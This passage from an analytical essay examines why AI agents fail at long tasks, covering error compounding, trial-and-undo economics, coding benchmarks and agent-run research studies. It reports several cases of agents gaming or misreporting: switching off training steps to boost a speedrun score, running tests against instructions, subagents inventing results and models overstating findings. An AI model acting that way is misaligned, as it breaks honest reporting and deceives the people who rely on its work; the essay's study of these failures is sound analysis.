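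Qwen3's thinking models, which reason at length before answering, did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The models' reasoning also did not refer back to earlier answers, so they may have treated each turn as a new problem.

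Self-conditioning can't explain why the models without reasoning made their first mistake, because it begins only after an error. It matters most in tasks where an agent is allowed to make mistakes and fix them. If seeing a mistake makes the next one more likely, the agent is least reliable when it needs to fix something. Sinha and colleagues also found signs of the effect in more realistic agent tests, including WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

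Another test measured the longest list of numbers that each model could add correctly in a single turn at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four additions, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error per 10,000 additions. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these. Addition is also an imperfect test of long sequences, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in separate groups.

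### The same steps inside a longer task

If length itself makes each step harder, the simple pⁿ formula is too optimistic about long tasks. Zhao tested this with a chain of calculations. The model received a starting value and two lists of numbers, a and b, and computed each new value as

x(k) = a(k) × x(k−1) + b(k)

Each step needs only the previous value and the next entry in each list, so looking ahead doesn't help. Zhao created 100 such chains of 48 steps each and gave Qwen3-8B both the full chains and, as separate tasks, their first 24 steps. The model attempted every version eight times, with written reasoning. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, but got the same first 24 steps right in 573 (72%) when the chain continued to step 48.

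Most of this drop came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens but lowered accuracy even when Zhao asked for just the first 24 values. With gpt-oss-20b, another open model, the success rate on the first 48 steps was about 32 percentage points lower in a 96-step chain than in a 48-step one. The longer lists accounted for about half of that drop.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, the model's error rate returned to that of a short task. Dividing long work into pieces can therefore make an agent more reliable even when no step requires planning, but only if someone or something checks the value passed from each piece to the next.

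The result also weakens the evidence for rising hazard rates in METR's data. Zhao's method relies on the early steps of long tasks being as hard as those of short tasks, but in this experiment they were harder. However, the experiment tested arithmetic rather than agents, and nobody has shown that the early steps of METR's longer tasks are also harder.

### Training on longer sequences

Length also causes problems during training. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026, accepted at ICML), Kim, Cho and colleagues built tasks that had the same decision rules and reasoning structure but needed different numbers of actions. According to labindex's entry on the study, *horizon length*, the main model was the small Qwen3-1.7B, and one task was Sudoku, where the number of empty cells set the length.

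Longer sequences alone made training severely unstable. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to exploration, the search for actions that earn a reward. A model that gets 90% of steps right completes a five-step task 59% of the time but a sixty-step task less than once in 500 attempts. If only complete solutions earn a reward, the model will hardly ever receive one on the longer task, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

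The other cause is credit assignment, which means working out which actions led to the result. A model that fails after 60 moves may have made 59 good moves and one bad one, but a single reward at the end doesn't identify the bad one. This happens even when every move is simple, so unstable training on a long task is not evidence that the task requires deep lookahead.

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports two remedies, letting the model use larger actions that each combine several steps and dividing the goal into subgoals. Both made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. But larger actions also reduce decision depth, and Rush Hour normally requires some planning, so the improvement there could have come partly from shallower decisions. The comparison between lengths is better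 evidence about the effect of length, because the rules for choosing each action stayed the same.

It also helps to start with short tasks and lengthen them gradually. *h1* (2025) analyses a simplified chain of steps and proves that, when training uses the full length and gives a reward only at the end, the number of attempts needed per update grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Gradual lengthening avoids this growth and is equivalent, in that model, to rewarding every step. *Long-MDR* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that research questions using search tools. With a fixed limit of 75 turns, performance declined as training continued, and early runs often contained long stretches of useless actions after the agent had lost its way. The researchers therefore began with a lower limit and raised it as the agent improved.

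Kim and colleagues found that models trained on shortened tasks also did better on longer versions they had not trained on. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), however, Qwen3-1.7B learned to complete four-step tasks perfectly by imitating correct examples, but completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. Beyond the fourth step of the eight-step tasks, it chose the right action 68.8% of the time when given a correct history. At that rate, it would get four steps in a row right 22% of the time (0.688⁴), close to the observed 25%. In the sixteen-step tasks, its accuracy beyond the fourth step was only 50.4%, at which rate it would get twelve steps in a row right about once in 4,000 attempts.

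## Coding and optimisation tasks with quick feedback and cheap undo

In the arithmetic tests just described, the model had no way to find out that an answer was wrong, whereas programmers have many ways to detect errors. An agent that can run its code after every change, and undo the change if it fails, can often try an action instead of having to predict the result.

### From bug report to passing tests

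A compiler translates source code into a form the machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected output. A profiler measures how long each part of a running program takes, so an agent optimising the program doesn't have to infer from the code which parts are slow. Version control, usually Git, stores snapshots of the files and can restore an earlier snapshot with a single command.

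In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe how agents usually combine these tools to fix a bug. The agent inspects the code, proposes a patch, runs the tests and revises the patch. Suppose a user reports that a calendar library crashes when it adds one month to 31 January. The agent writes and runs a three-line script that makes the same calculation. The script crashes, which confirms the report, and the error message gives the file and line. The code there adds one to the month without changing the day, which produces 31 February.

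The agent's first patch sets the day to 28 whenever the new month is February. The script now works, but when the agent runs the library's existing tests, one that checks for 29 February in a leap year fails. The agent restores the old file and writes a patch that looks up the last day of the new month instead. The script works, all the tests pass, and the agent submits the patch.

The agent didn't need to think of leap years before writing the first patch, as a careful programmer would have, because it could run the tests in one step and restore the file in another.

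### What a wrong branch costs

An agent that takes a wrong branch loses the d steps it takes before the error shows, plus the u steps it needs to undo them. If it chooses wrongly with probability q, the expected cost of trying first and correcting later is

q × (d + u).

Alternatively, the agent can spend L steps investigating before it chooses, which lowers the probability of a wrong choice to e. The expected cost is then

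L + e × (d + u).

Trial takes less work when (q − e) × (d + u) is less than L. The steps of the right branch don't appear in either formula, because the agent has to take them anyway.

Suppose an agent has two equally plausible fixes for a bug, so the probability of a wrong choice, q, is 0.5. A wrong fix takes two steps to write and test and one step to undo. Reading the surrounding code for ten steps would reduce q to 0.1. Trying a fix immediately adds 1.5 steps on average, while reading first adds 10.3.

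Suppose instead that the wrong fix fails only in a load test 200 steps later, and removing it takes another 100 steps because other code now depends on it. Trial then takes 150 steps on average, compared with 40 for reading first. With these probabilities, lookahead is better when a wrong branch wastes more than 25 steps.

For an agent that judges its work only by the tests, d is roughly the decision depth. Easy undo does not reduce d. Version control can restore the files from 200 steps ago in one step, but this also discards any good work the agent has done since. It also cannot recover other losses, such as money spent on computing.

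The model also assumes the agent knows which choice caused the failure. If the load test fails after twenty separate choices, the agent may undo several correct ones before it finds the wrong one, so a failure detected late usually takes more work to fix than the formula predicts.

### RE-Bench and the value of more time

Six of the seven RE-Bench tasks are close to ideal for trial and error. The agent can check its score at any time, so it can make a change, look at the score, and keep or discard the change. In the seventh task, the agent must use small experiments to predict the best set-up for a larger training run, and it doesn't see its score while it works.

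Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) reports that in 2024 the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when each had a total of two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the AI systems. A person's attempt at one of these tasks lasts about eight hours, so 32 hours is roughly four attempts.

An agent that can see its score can, for example, split eight hours into sixteen independent half-hour attempts and submit the best result. If each short attempt reaches a target score with probability p, the probability that at least one of N attempts reaches it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at 10% and sixteen attempts, this is about 81%, so a single eight-hour attempt is better only if it succeeds more often than that. *AI Agents Speed Up GPU Kernels 1.81x with Scaffolding*, a summary of METR's work, reports that o3-mini kept improving its code for graphics chips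 up to 300 attempts.

If an agent succeeds in a half-hour attempt, no decision in that attempt can have required the agent to look more than half an hour ahead. The attempts are independent, so the successful one did not use lessons from the others. This limit on decision depth is loose, because an agent can take hundreds of actions in half an hour, and it applies only to the score that the short attempts reached.

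Repeated attempts can also make up for a lack of foresight. An agent that guesses blindly at four two-way choices gets all four right once in sixteen attempts on average. If an agent needs sixteen attempts to succeed, the task may contain several deep decisions that the agent can't judge at all.

Running an agent twice usually doesn't double its gain, even when it does better than a person in two hours. METR (2026) explains this with a model based on apple-picking, in which an agent can reach only some of the apples. Suppose a program has twenty possible improvements and the agent can find eight. Its first run finds six. A second independent run finds mostly the same ones, and even a run that starts from the improved program can add only two. A person who can find all twenty, but more slowly, will start behind the agent and eventually overtake it.

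This would reproduce the 2024 results even if none of the improvements required lookahead, because the twelve that the agent misses may only require specialist knowledge. Some of the twelve could require lookahead, though. For example, a new training method might slow a program down until the agent readjusts three other settings. An agent that keeps only changes that immediately improve the score would discard the method after one run, even though it measured the slowdown correctly.

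### Optimisation tasks in 2026

METR also ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The agents started from a record of 85.56 seconds. Based on interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that a further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,400 of labour. It also estimated that the agents' expenditure horizons, the budgets at which people become more cost-effective than each agent, ranged from zero to about $3,000. By comparison, The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives an estimate of $250,000 for all the human effort on the contest.

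GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured the final programs again. Training times vary by chance from run to run, and these two models had kept changes whose test runs happened to be fast. If an agent tries a hundred useless changes and runs each one once, about half will look like improvements.

Checking a small gain takes much longer. If running times typically vary by 1% and a change saves 0.5%, the agent needs about 32 runs of each version before the difference is twice its standard error. At 85 seconds per run, that comparison takes about an hour and a half of machine time. In most of METR's runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost, although METR thinks its set-up was inefficient.

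*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest to train an image classifier. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved their scores mostly by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable introduced new ideas. The post calls the older models' changes "shallow" in the sense that they were minor modifications. This is different from having little decision depth, since a new idea can also improve the score on the first run.

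METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Models working alone have also improved, and in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that these models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

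People's 2024 advantage at long time budgets is therefore weak evidence about current models. The newer results also do not show that models have become better at looking ahead, since greater knowledge or more reliable testing could produce the same improvement.

### Removing test execution

If agents rely on trial and error instead of lookahead, they should do much worse when they can't run code. Lin and colleagues tested this on 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from public Python projects, taking 100 each from its Lite and Verified subsets. In one condition, they told agents not to run tests or project scripts and didn't provide the software the projects needed to run. The agents could still read, search and edit files.

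| Agent and model | Selection | Fixed without execution | Fixed with unrestricted execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13% | 14% |

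Execution made almost no difference, and Claude Code used less than half as many tokens without it. Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite the instruction not to, so the researchers repeated the Verified condition with the test commands blocked, and Claude Code fixed 63% of the bugs.

The likely reason is that the first guess was usually good enough. Claude Code and Codex made only one edit in 54% to 66% of runs, with or without execution. In more than 95% of successful runs, they changed at least one of the right files. In the cost model, q is small for these bugs, so trial can correct few mistakes. The models may have traced the consequences of a patch in their reasoning or recognised a familiar kind of bug, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

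The models may also have seen some of the fixes during training. Lin and colleagues argue against this because execution made no difference to Qwen2.5-Coder either, and its training data ends before the release of Verified. That is weak evidence, since Verified is a selection of older bugs whose fixes were already public, and Qwen fixed only about one bug in ten. The samples are also small, and the researchers could formally rule out a difference of more than five percentage points only for Codex on Verified.

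Other experiments suggest that the kind of feedback matters. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) presents a two-stage system that writes tests to reproduce a bug, then uses them to diagnose the running program. Removing either stage lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success rate by 8 to 10 percentage points on bugs harder than those in Verified. The sample was only 50 bugs, so the drop amounts to four or five fixes. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) found that agents fixed more bugs when given a small set of relevant tests than when given a larger set that included irrelevant ones.

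Lin and colleagues suggest that too much test output can crowd out other information in a small model's prompt. Qwen did best, fixing 14% of Lite and 17% of Verified, when they gave it a budget of one test run. But the budget was only an instruction, and by their counts Qwen attempted about as many test runs as it did with no limit. The improvement therefore probably didn't come from less test output.

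In all these experiments, the agents could undo their edits. Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment that removes only this ability. Removing it would probably have had little effect on the bugs that Lin and colleagues used, because the stronger agents made no second edit in most runs. Being able to undo edits should matter more in long optimisation runs, where an agent tries and discards many changes.

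### Messy tasks and unclear feedback

SWE-bench tasks start with a description of what is wrong, which gives the agent something to check. *SWE-sweep* (2026) tests whether agents can find and fix many bugs in a project without such descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 2.9% of the bugs, compared with 75.3% when it was also given the original bug reports.

Sol fixed only 19.2% of the bugs even when it was given the files and line numbers that the correct fixes had changed, which weakens the paper's conclusion that finding the bugs is the hard part. Those locations don't show what the code should do, whereas a bug report usually does, and an agent can turn the report into a test. Without that information, running the code is of limited use because the agent doesn't know which results would be wrong.

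In a 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors meant to capture how real work differs from test tasks. The factors include whether the task is novel, whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

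Several of these factors make trial and error harder. With limited resources, an agent can try fewer wrong paths, and if the environment has changed, it may be unable to return to an earlier state. But novelty could lower success rates simply because the model knows less about the task. The overall messiness score combines all these effects, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from poor feedback. The failed runs that the researchers read are more direct but less systematic evidence. In those runs, agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback and when they had to search for relevant information.

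### Passing tests without solving the task

The most serious objection to relying on trial is that an agent can pass every test it runs and still be wrong. The patched calendar library correctly adds one month to 31 January and gets 28 February. But a billing program that dates each invoice one month after the previous one will then send the next on 28 March, and every later one on the 28th instead of at the end of the month. The fault may only be noticed months later, in a different program. In the cost model, d has gone from two steps to several months.

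Lin and colleagues found that this gap between tests and correct behaviour is common. They looked at the bugs that an agent failed to fix both with and without execution. Among the unrestricted runs on these bugs in which the agent tested its patch, Claude Code's own tests passed at least once in 81% and Codex's in all of them, but the official tests rejected the patches. These figures probably overstate how often the agents had good reason to think they had finished, because a run counts even if other tests failed later.

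Official tests can miss faults as well. *SWE-ABS* (2026) ran newly written tests on patches that had passed the original tests in SWE-bench Verified and found that the published success rates were inflated. Tests can also be too strict. In *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did much worse when the researchers withheld the detailed requirements, partly because the tests then rejected valid solutions that used different names or interfaces. An agent that runs overly strict tests while working may undo a correct change.

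Agents that optimise for a visible score can also raise it without improving the work. The Decoder reports that models in METR's NanoGPT runs tried shortcuts such as switching off parts of training just before the finish, which improved the measured result but would have been useless in practice. METR has also found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

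Better tests can reveal faults early that would otherwise appear late. If the agent thinks of the billing program, it can write a test that adds a month twice, and it will find the fault as quickly as it found the leap-year problem. But to think of that test, it has to anticipate how people will use the library, and it can't learn this from the compiler or the existing tests.

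## Experiments and designs that are costly to reverse

The fault in the calendar library took months to appear, but a programmer could then correct it in minutes. A fault in a training run that uses up a project's whole budget may appear within an hour, but nobody can get the money back. An agent has reason to think before acting in both cases, about faults that could appear late in the first and about spending it can't undo in the second.

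### Three properties of a commitment

An action is irreversible if nothing the agent does afterwards can restore the earlier state. Spending money on computing is irreversible, and so is looking at test data that should have stayed hidden until the end of a study. An action is hard to reverse if the agent can restore the earlier state, but only with a lot of work. An action's quality is slow to show if many more steps pass before a bad choice looks any different from a good one. An action can have one of these properties without the others, although people often call all three "irreversible".

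| Decision | Undoing it | When a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the only copy of a dataset | Impossible | At once |
| Renaming a function that 400 outside programs call | Possible, with weeks of work | Within minutes |
| Scheduling a backup that skips 29 February | One changed line | Up to four years later |
| Spending the last of a budget on a badly configured training run | Impossible | When the run ends |

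Only slowness increases decision depth. Difficulty of reversal just makes more investigation worthwhile, as in the earlier trial-and-undo model. For example, an agent about to delete the only copy of a dataset has to look just one step ahead, because the loss is obvious as soon as the file is gone. But it has to predict that step, since it can't learn by trying unless it copies the dataset first.

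A task may also take many hours but very few steps. An agent that launches a three-day training run and then reads the result has taken two actions. The OpenRSI Index, an early-stage benchmark in which agents try to improve on human recipes for training models, lists sample tasks that need 5,815 to 20,864 H100-hours per run (an H100-hour is one Nvidia H100 chip running for an hour). A run of 18,432 H100-hours would occupy 256 chips for three days. It would cost about $37,000 at an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, so an agent with a budget of $111,000 could try three times.

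### A budget for three training runs

Suppose a team has made eight changes to its training recipe. Seven help and one ruins the model, but nobody knows which one does. The team wants a model trained with exactly the seven good changes, and it can do at most three full runs, including the one that produces the final model.

The agent could remove a different one of the eight suspect changes in each of its three runs. Any of these runs might produce the wanted model, and the chance that one does is 3/8, or 37.5%. Alternatively, the agent could remove four changes together in the first run. That run can't produce the wanted model, because it leaves out at least three good changes, but it shows which group of four contains the bad one. The agent can then use the other two runs to remove two of the four remaining suspect changes, one at a time, which gives it a 50% chance of success.

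Which first run looks better depends on how far ahead the agent looks:

| Runs considered | Chance of success if the first run removes one change | Chance of success if the first run removes four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/8 | 2/8 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 4/8 |

If each run counts as a step and the agent judges a plan by its chance of producing the wanted model, the first decision has a depth of three. With money for eight runs, the agent could remove one change at a time and be sure of succeeding without lookahead. The depth comes from the shortage of runs, because the science is the same in both cases.

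Knowledge can again replace lookahead. An engineer who spots the bad change by reading the code needs only one run. The agent could also test all eight changes on models that cost a hundredth as much to train, for a total of 8% of the cost of one full run. This works only if the bad change also ruins small models, and the agent has to judge whether it will.

Noise weakens the case for planning. If the first run points to the wrong group of four a quarter of the time, the cleverer plan succeeds in 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of cases, no more often than removing one change at a time. To benefit from planning ahead, the agent also has to know how reliable each result is.

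### Weak tests of good ideas

An experimenter usually has to choose the size of an experiment before any data arrive. The choice determines the experiment's power, which is the probability that it will detect an effect that really exists. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and the agent tests it with an experiment that has a power of 30% and gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the result is negative, the probability that the idea is right is still

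(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 42%.

With a power of 90%, the same calculation gives about 10%. An agent that drops ideas after one low-power test discards good ones almost as readily as bad ones. It may never notice, because an abandoned idea produces no more evidence. But the agent can estimate the test's power before it starts, so it doesn't have to foresee any of this step by step.

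This mistake was central to two research projects that agents carried out in 2026. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave the questions to agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and had authors from the original teams grade the results as conference reviewers. The first question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The second was how to detect when the data in a table have shifted from the data that a table-prediction model such as TabPFN was given to learn from.

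Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 for model calls, additional money for GPUs, and full web access. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 ("Reject") and the TabPFN paper got a 1 ("Strong Reject").

In its first 14 hours, the TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them after small experiments with artificial data shifts. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". The personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

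### Why the two papers failed

Lack of knowledge explains little of this. The reviewers were impressed by the agents' reading of the literature and found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. The agents also did all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of experiments on GPUs. Their final papers cited fewer sources than the human ones, though, with 36 references against 69 for TabPFN and 16 against 52 for personas.

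Dishonesty explains even less, since Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents started with ambitious claims and gave them up when the results were negative. In five cases a subagent, a helper launched by the main agent, invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent caught it every time. The papers overclaimed only by treating weak negative results as strong ones.

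The role of lookahead is harder to judge. A researcher with foresight might have seen on the first day that hasty tests would leave nothing worth publishing, but the agents soon got this information by sending their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The TabPFN agent had more than 100 hours left when it ran out of approaches, and it could have launched a subagent with no memory of the failed ones. Both agents instead narrowed their claims and added caveats.

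Short-sightedness could still be to blame. An agent that abandons a finished draft has nothing to submit for a day or two, and the benefit comes only later. If it judges its position by the quality of the current draft, adding a caveat will always look better than starting again. The study's coauthors disagreed about the underlying cause, and the possible causes they proposed included myopia, a lack of creativity and fixation on an early conclusion. The instructions may also have contributed, because they required a paper and didn't let the agents report failure.

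To separate these explanations, researchers could return an agent to the fourteenth hour and forbid it from writing the negative paper. If it then found a good approach, its original mistake was to stop looking. If it found nothing, it probably lacked ideas. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents would have continued the same way even with several more weeks, so a longer deadline would not have shown which explanation was right.

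The most direct evidence is for poor taste, meaning not knowing which problems matter. The AI reviewers mentioned the faults that the human experts considered fatal, such as hand-picked examples, but listed them among many small complaints and gave them all about the same weight.

The clearest planning failure came when the researchers repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The Opus agents had finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, but Sol spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses before running any at a larger scale, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. Sol was spending roughly $60 an hour, while a budget of $3,000 over six days allows about $21. Comparing these rates on the first day would have been enough to avoid the problem, without deep lookahead.

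These results come from two research questions and five runs, two of which were pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Still, a slight bias is unlikely to have lowered the scores of good papers to 1 and 2. Stronger models have come out since, which is a larger reason for caution.

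### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each had thousands of dollars for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, a problem the two research projects did not have. Overstatement alone can't explain the small gains, but it could have contributed if the models relied on their overstated results and stopped too early, as an agent might after one lucky run.

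Missing knowledge was part of the problem. Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better but didn't fully solve the task, possibly because they failed to implement or tune the method properly. Newer models also tend to be more capable in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the knowledge helped.

Fable's 2% may also be a poor measure of its ability. Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their study because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's capabilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in Epoch's test, the score partly reflects those limits.

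The cost of experiments can't fully explain why models invent so little. Prime Intellect ran Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other models, without internet access, on a training task that gave them regular feedback and a score to improve. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the components that worked all resembled published ones.

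Lookahead could still matter for invention. An agent may never think of a new method, or it may try one and drop it before readjusting the other settings, as in the earlier optimisation example. Only the second failure is a short-sighted decision, but the final scores are the same. To tell the two apart, someone would have to search the logs for promising ideas that the model tried and dropped, and then develop those ideas further.

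### Judgement without a quick score

METR's November 2026 tests included tasks whose results no program can quickly score. Models had to design new AI evaluations in one of these tasks and score philosophical arguments in another, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues found that agents did somewhat worse on costlier tasks and showed poorer judgement than experts where feedback was unclear or slow. They also found that agents were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

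METR's researchers graded the evaluation designs and considered none of them useful, though the newest models were getting close. They rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The models were worse than humans at scoring the philosophical arguments.

Scoring an argument takes almost no lookahead, because the whole argument is there to read and nothing the model does changes what comes next. A model that scores arguments badly has poor judgement or lacks knowledge of the subject, rather than a planning problem. This task is therefore useful evidence that models can fall behind experts on work that can't be scored quickly, even when decision depth is low.

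Designing an evaluation is closer to the hard-to-reverse decisions this section covers. The designer has to anticipate how models will respond, whether they can cheat, and whether the results will distinguish a strong model from a weak one. A flaw may not appear until someone has built and run the evaluation. But an expert who has seen many evaluations fail can recognize a bad design by reading it. The models' weak designs could therefore come from not looking ahead or from lacking that experience, and grading the finished design doesn't show which.

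Other evaluations show the same contrast between checkable and open-ended work. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. On a separate open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but only for verifiable tasks, and relied mainly on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun and on information from Anthropic. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

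Agents might do badly at tasks where bad decisions take longest to show because the decisions are deep, or because they have had little training on such tasks. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, so models get less practice at tasks of that kind. METR's results fit both explanations and therefore don't show that agents fail wherever they need to look far ahead.

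### Building on earlier code

A software decision often becomes hard to reverse because other people's programs come to depend on it. Suppose a weather service publishes temperatures as plain numbers in Fahrenheit and later wants to use Celsius. The change takes a minute before anyone uses the service, but 200 hours once 400 outside programs read those numbers and each needs half an hour of work. If the service adds a second web address for Celsius and keeps the old one, nobody else has to change anything, but the team has two addresses to maintain.

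The team could have avoided much of this by publishing the unit with the number and versioning the interface from the start. A programmer can follow these conventions without imagining any of the 400 programs, because other people have already done the lookahead. A model that has read a great deal of code will know many such conventions.

Most coding benchmarks can't measure how well agents make design choices that are costly to reverse, because the task ends as soon as the tests pass. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) presents a benchmark in which agents have to keep extending their own code. It has 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints, about five per problem. The instructions specify only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal design and then build on it.

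As of March 2026, the best agent passed 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%), and no agent solved a whole problem. The second result adds little to the first, because an agent that passed each checkpoint independently at that rate would pass five in a row less than once in 10,000 attempts, even if its early designs did no harm.

The condition of the code is better evidence. As the agents continued, complexity became more concentrated in a few places and a larger share of the code became redundant. Both changes happened faster than in a sample of Python projects maintained by people. Instructions to the agents could improve the quality of the first version, but they didn't stop the decline afterwards.

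A better first version did not slow the decline, which suggests that the agents did damage with each later change as well as through a poor opening design. For example, an agent that needs a second kind of report can copy the code for the first kind and alter a few lines. The tests pass immediately, and the duplicate causes no trouble until a later request affects both reports. Reorganising the code first would take longer and pass no extra tests, so an agent that judges its work by the tests will always copy the code.

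Greedy steps added up to a bad result here, but an evaluator that also penalised duplicate code could address this without deeper lookahead, because it would favour reorganising immediately. *SlopCodeBench* doesn't show how much the untidy code contributed to the failures. A direct test would give the same agent the same checkpoint twice, once with its own code and once with a clean version that does the same things, and compare the success rates.

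Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that fixing issues in a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort than fixing them soon after they arose. Software engineers have long believed that a fault takes far more work to fix the later someone deals with it, which, if true, would mean that early decisions generally deserve a lot of foresight. The researchers suggest that this effect may be a relic of the past that now occurs only in certain kinds of projects.

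Their result is good evidence against a general rule, but a few decisions could still take much longer to reverse late. Suppose a project has 1,000 faults. For 990 of them, a fix takes two hours at any time. The other ten are in the basic design and take two hours to fix early or 100 hours to fix late. A typical late fix still takes two hours, but those ten faults account for a third of all the late repair time. Records of completed fixes may also miss the worst cases, because a team that can't spare the time to replace a bad data format may work around it for years and never record a repair.

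Menzies and colleagues studied human teams, and their finding may not carry over to agents, which may leave code that is harder to change. If it does carry over, an agent can safely put off most problems until they appear. It would need to look far ahead only for the few choices that later work will depend on, such as a storage format or a public interface. It can often recognise these by their type before it knows what will go wrong.

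## A compiler built by parallel agents, and the limits of modular design

If an agent has to look far ahead for only a few choices, it should be able to build a very large program mostly in steps that need little lookahead. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes a project on that scale. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code, or about 50 per session, and can build a working Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for three types of processor.

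### Where the work split

No agent directed the others. An agent claimed a job by adding a text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same job, Git made the second one choose another. The agent then did the work, merged its changes with the other agents' changes and deleted the file. Every session began with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept notes on the project's state and on failed approaches.

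Agents usually picked what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem, which is close to a greedy policy with test results as the evaluator. They may have looked ahead within a session, but any plan that lasted longer had to be in the notes or the code, because the model's activations did not carry over between sessions.

The work split easily while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could fix a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program. Then the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, which is one giant task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

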